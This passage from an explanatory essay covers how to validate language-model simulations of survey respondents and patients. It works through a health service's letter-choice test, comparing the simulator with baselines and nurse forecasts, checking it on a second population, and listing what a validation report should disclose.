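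Kang examined a subtler human regularity. For two yes-or-no questions, the chance that a person's two answers differ is nearly the same in either order, although the share saying yes to each question changes. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the chances were 0.221 and 0.225, and other researchers found that the rule held approximately in 72 datasets. It looks like a demanding test, but Kang proves that a very simple mechanism passes it. Suppose shares a and b of people say yes to each question when it comes first. On the second question, everyone repeats their first answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if it had come first. The chance that the answers differ is then

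(1 − r) · [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b],

which stays the same if a and b change places. When Kang tried the test on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the model was almost certain of its answers for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey respondent. A model with so little variation reveals almost nothing about how order affects its answers.

Taillandier and colleagues treat this kind of robustness as a minimum even for exploratory simulations. The main patterns should hold across repeated runs, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, and data should be able to prove the simulation wrong.

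### Spread and the pattern of errors

The health service should also check which three pairs the strict simulator got wrong. Suppose 6 of the 20 pairs include a letter with a booked appointment, and all three errors are among them. The simulator is then right about all 14 of the other pairs but only 3 of these 6, which is no better than chance. Because letter B includes a booked appointment, the overall ratio of 5.25 would mislead the clinics.

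In Baltimore, the largest errors were on questions that depended on local conditions, such as how many neighbours people knew by name. Only 4 per cent of the simulated participants knew nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood, compared with 56 per cent of residents. The simulated answers also varied less than people's, and every simulated participant said they never cycled. A simulated patient might similarly know the clinic's opening hours and bus route better than most real patients.

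*Plausible but Not Valid* tests the whole pattern more strictly. It fitted a regression to simulated answers, predicting performance from attitudes and engagement, and then used the regression to predict the performance of real people. Most of the language models failed this test. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, ran identical analyses on human and simulated answers from a survey experiment about how accurate people think information is. The models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the size of the effects and the factors that strengthened or weakened them varied from model to model.

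Matching the human spread is the easiest of these checks to fake. The company can add random variation to the answers until the standard deviation is right, but this doesn't show which patients will come.

### Simple baselines and expert forecasts

A rule that never flags a pair would classify 12 of the 20 correctly, while the loose simulator gets only 10 right. The strict simulator gets 17, but the health service should also ask people who know the patients. Suppose a panel of nurses flags 6 of the 8 real effects and 3 of the 12 null pairs. Their ratio is 3, and they classify 15 pairs correctly. The strict simulator's two-pair lead could easily be due to chance.

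Companies and researchers can make a simulator look better by comparing it with a weak baseline. Manning and Horton's strategic mixture had an advantage of 1.54 over GPT-4o without special instructions but, as they report to their credit, only 1.22 over treating every number as equally likely. The uniform guess therefore predicted people better than ordinary GPT-4o did, and better than the two theories. *Probable but Not Valid* uses the frequency of each answer among other respondents as a baseline, which requires no information about the person being predicted. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues for testing simulations against baselines in several subject areas, because output that looks like survey data is not necessarily valid evidence.

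Some simulations beat simple alternatives. For average answers in Baltimore, the simulation reached a rank correlation of 0.71, while two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers reached only 0.22 and 0.19. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models people's answers to some questions from a 2024 election survey in Taiwan and had the models predict the same people's answers to other questions. The models were right 52 per cent of the time. A random forest (a standard statistical learning method) trained on answers from the same population was about 6 percentage points better. The models did fairly well without that training, but someone who already had such data would do better with the random forest.

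If the simulator matched expert forecasters, as GPT-4 roughly did on 70 survey experiments, the health service would be justified in using it where it would otherwise rely on a panel's guess. The service would not cancel a trial based on a panel's guess, so it would not be justified in cancelling one based on the simulator either.

### A second population

All 20 pairs involve patients of one health service. If the clinics are in another region, with more rural patients and more who speak Bengali, they need to know whether the simulator is as accurate for their patients. Suppose a second service runs the same kind of test, and the strict simulator flags 5 of 7 real effects and 6 of 13 null pairs. The ratio falls from 5.25 to about 1.5. The clinics should take this as a warning, although the drop could be partly chance, since the new ratio's interval, from 0.7 to 3.3, overlaps with the first.

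Published tests give good reason to expect such drops. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* which found that simulated answers were weak proxies for people's economic preferences across 74 countries. In Ku's Taiwanese survey, accuracy ranged from 67 per cent on party attitudes to 23 per cent on sovereignty, an issue with a particular history in Taiwan. Lam and colleagues cite an earlier study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

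The company would do better to choose a second population where the simulator seems most likely to fail, because success in one that closely resembles the first, such as the neighbouring county, would be weaker evidence that the result is general. If the simulator succeeds in the harder population, the clinics have reason to trust it with similar patients, though only for the outcomes and kinds of letter in the test.

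### What a report should disclose

Most of these ways of gaming a test work only if readers don't know what the researchers tried. Cummins (2025) warns in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that social scientists have paid too little attention to the many decisions involved in generating a simulated sample, and that the method could become another source of findings that nobody can replicate.

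Researchers have begun to write reporting standards. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural science. Researchers using the checklist first state what they used language models for, then report separately on each use where necessary. Separate reporting matters when one model plays the patients and another grades their replies. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends documenting model versions, prompts, settings and validation procedures, and stating clearly which findings come from simulation.

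For the health service's test, a useful report would include:

- the exact model version, its settings and the dates of the runs
- the full prompts, the source of the personas, and the number of other prompts, models and settings the company tried
- how many simulated answers the company discarded, and why
- which human data the company used to adjust the simulator, which it kept for testing, and when it registered its predictions
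- the results for all 20 pairs, including the null ones, with intervals and the scores of the baselines and the nurses
- the patients, letters and outcomes in the test, and any conclusion that goes beyond them
- any financial interest in the simulator

By this standard, the clinics' original result would read "a language model playing 1,000 patients chose letter B 72 per cent of the time, and no patient has yet received either letter".
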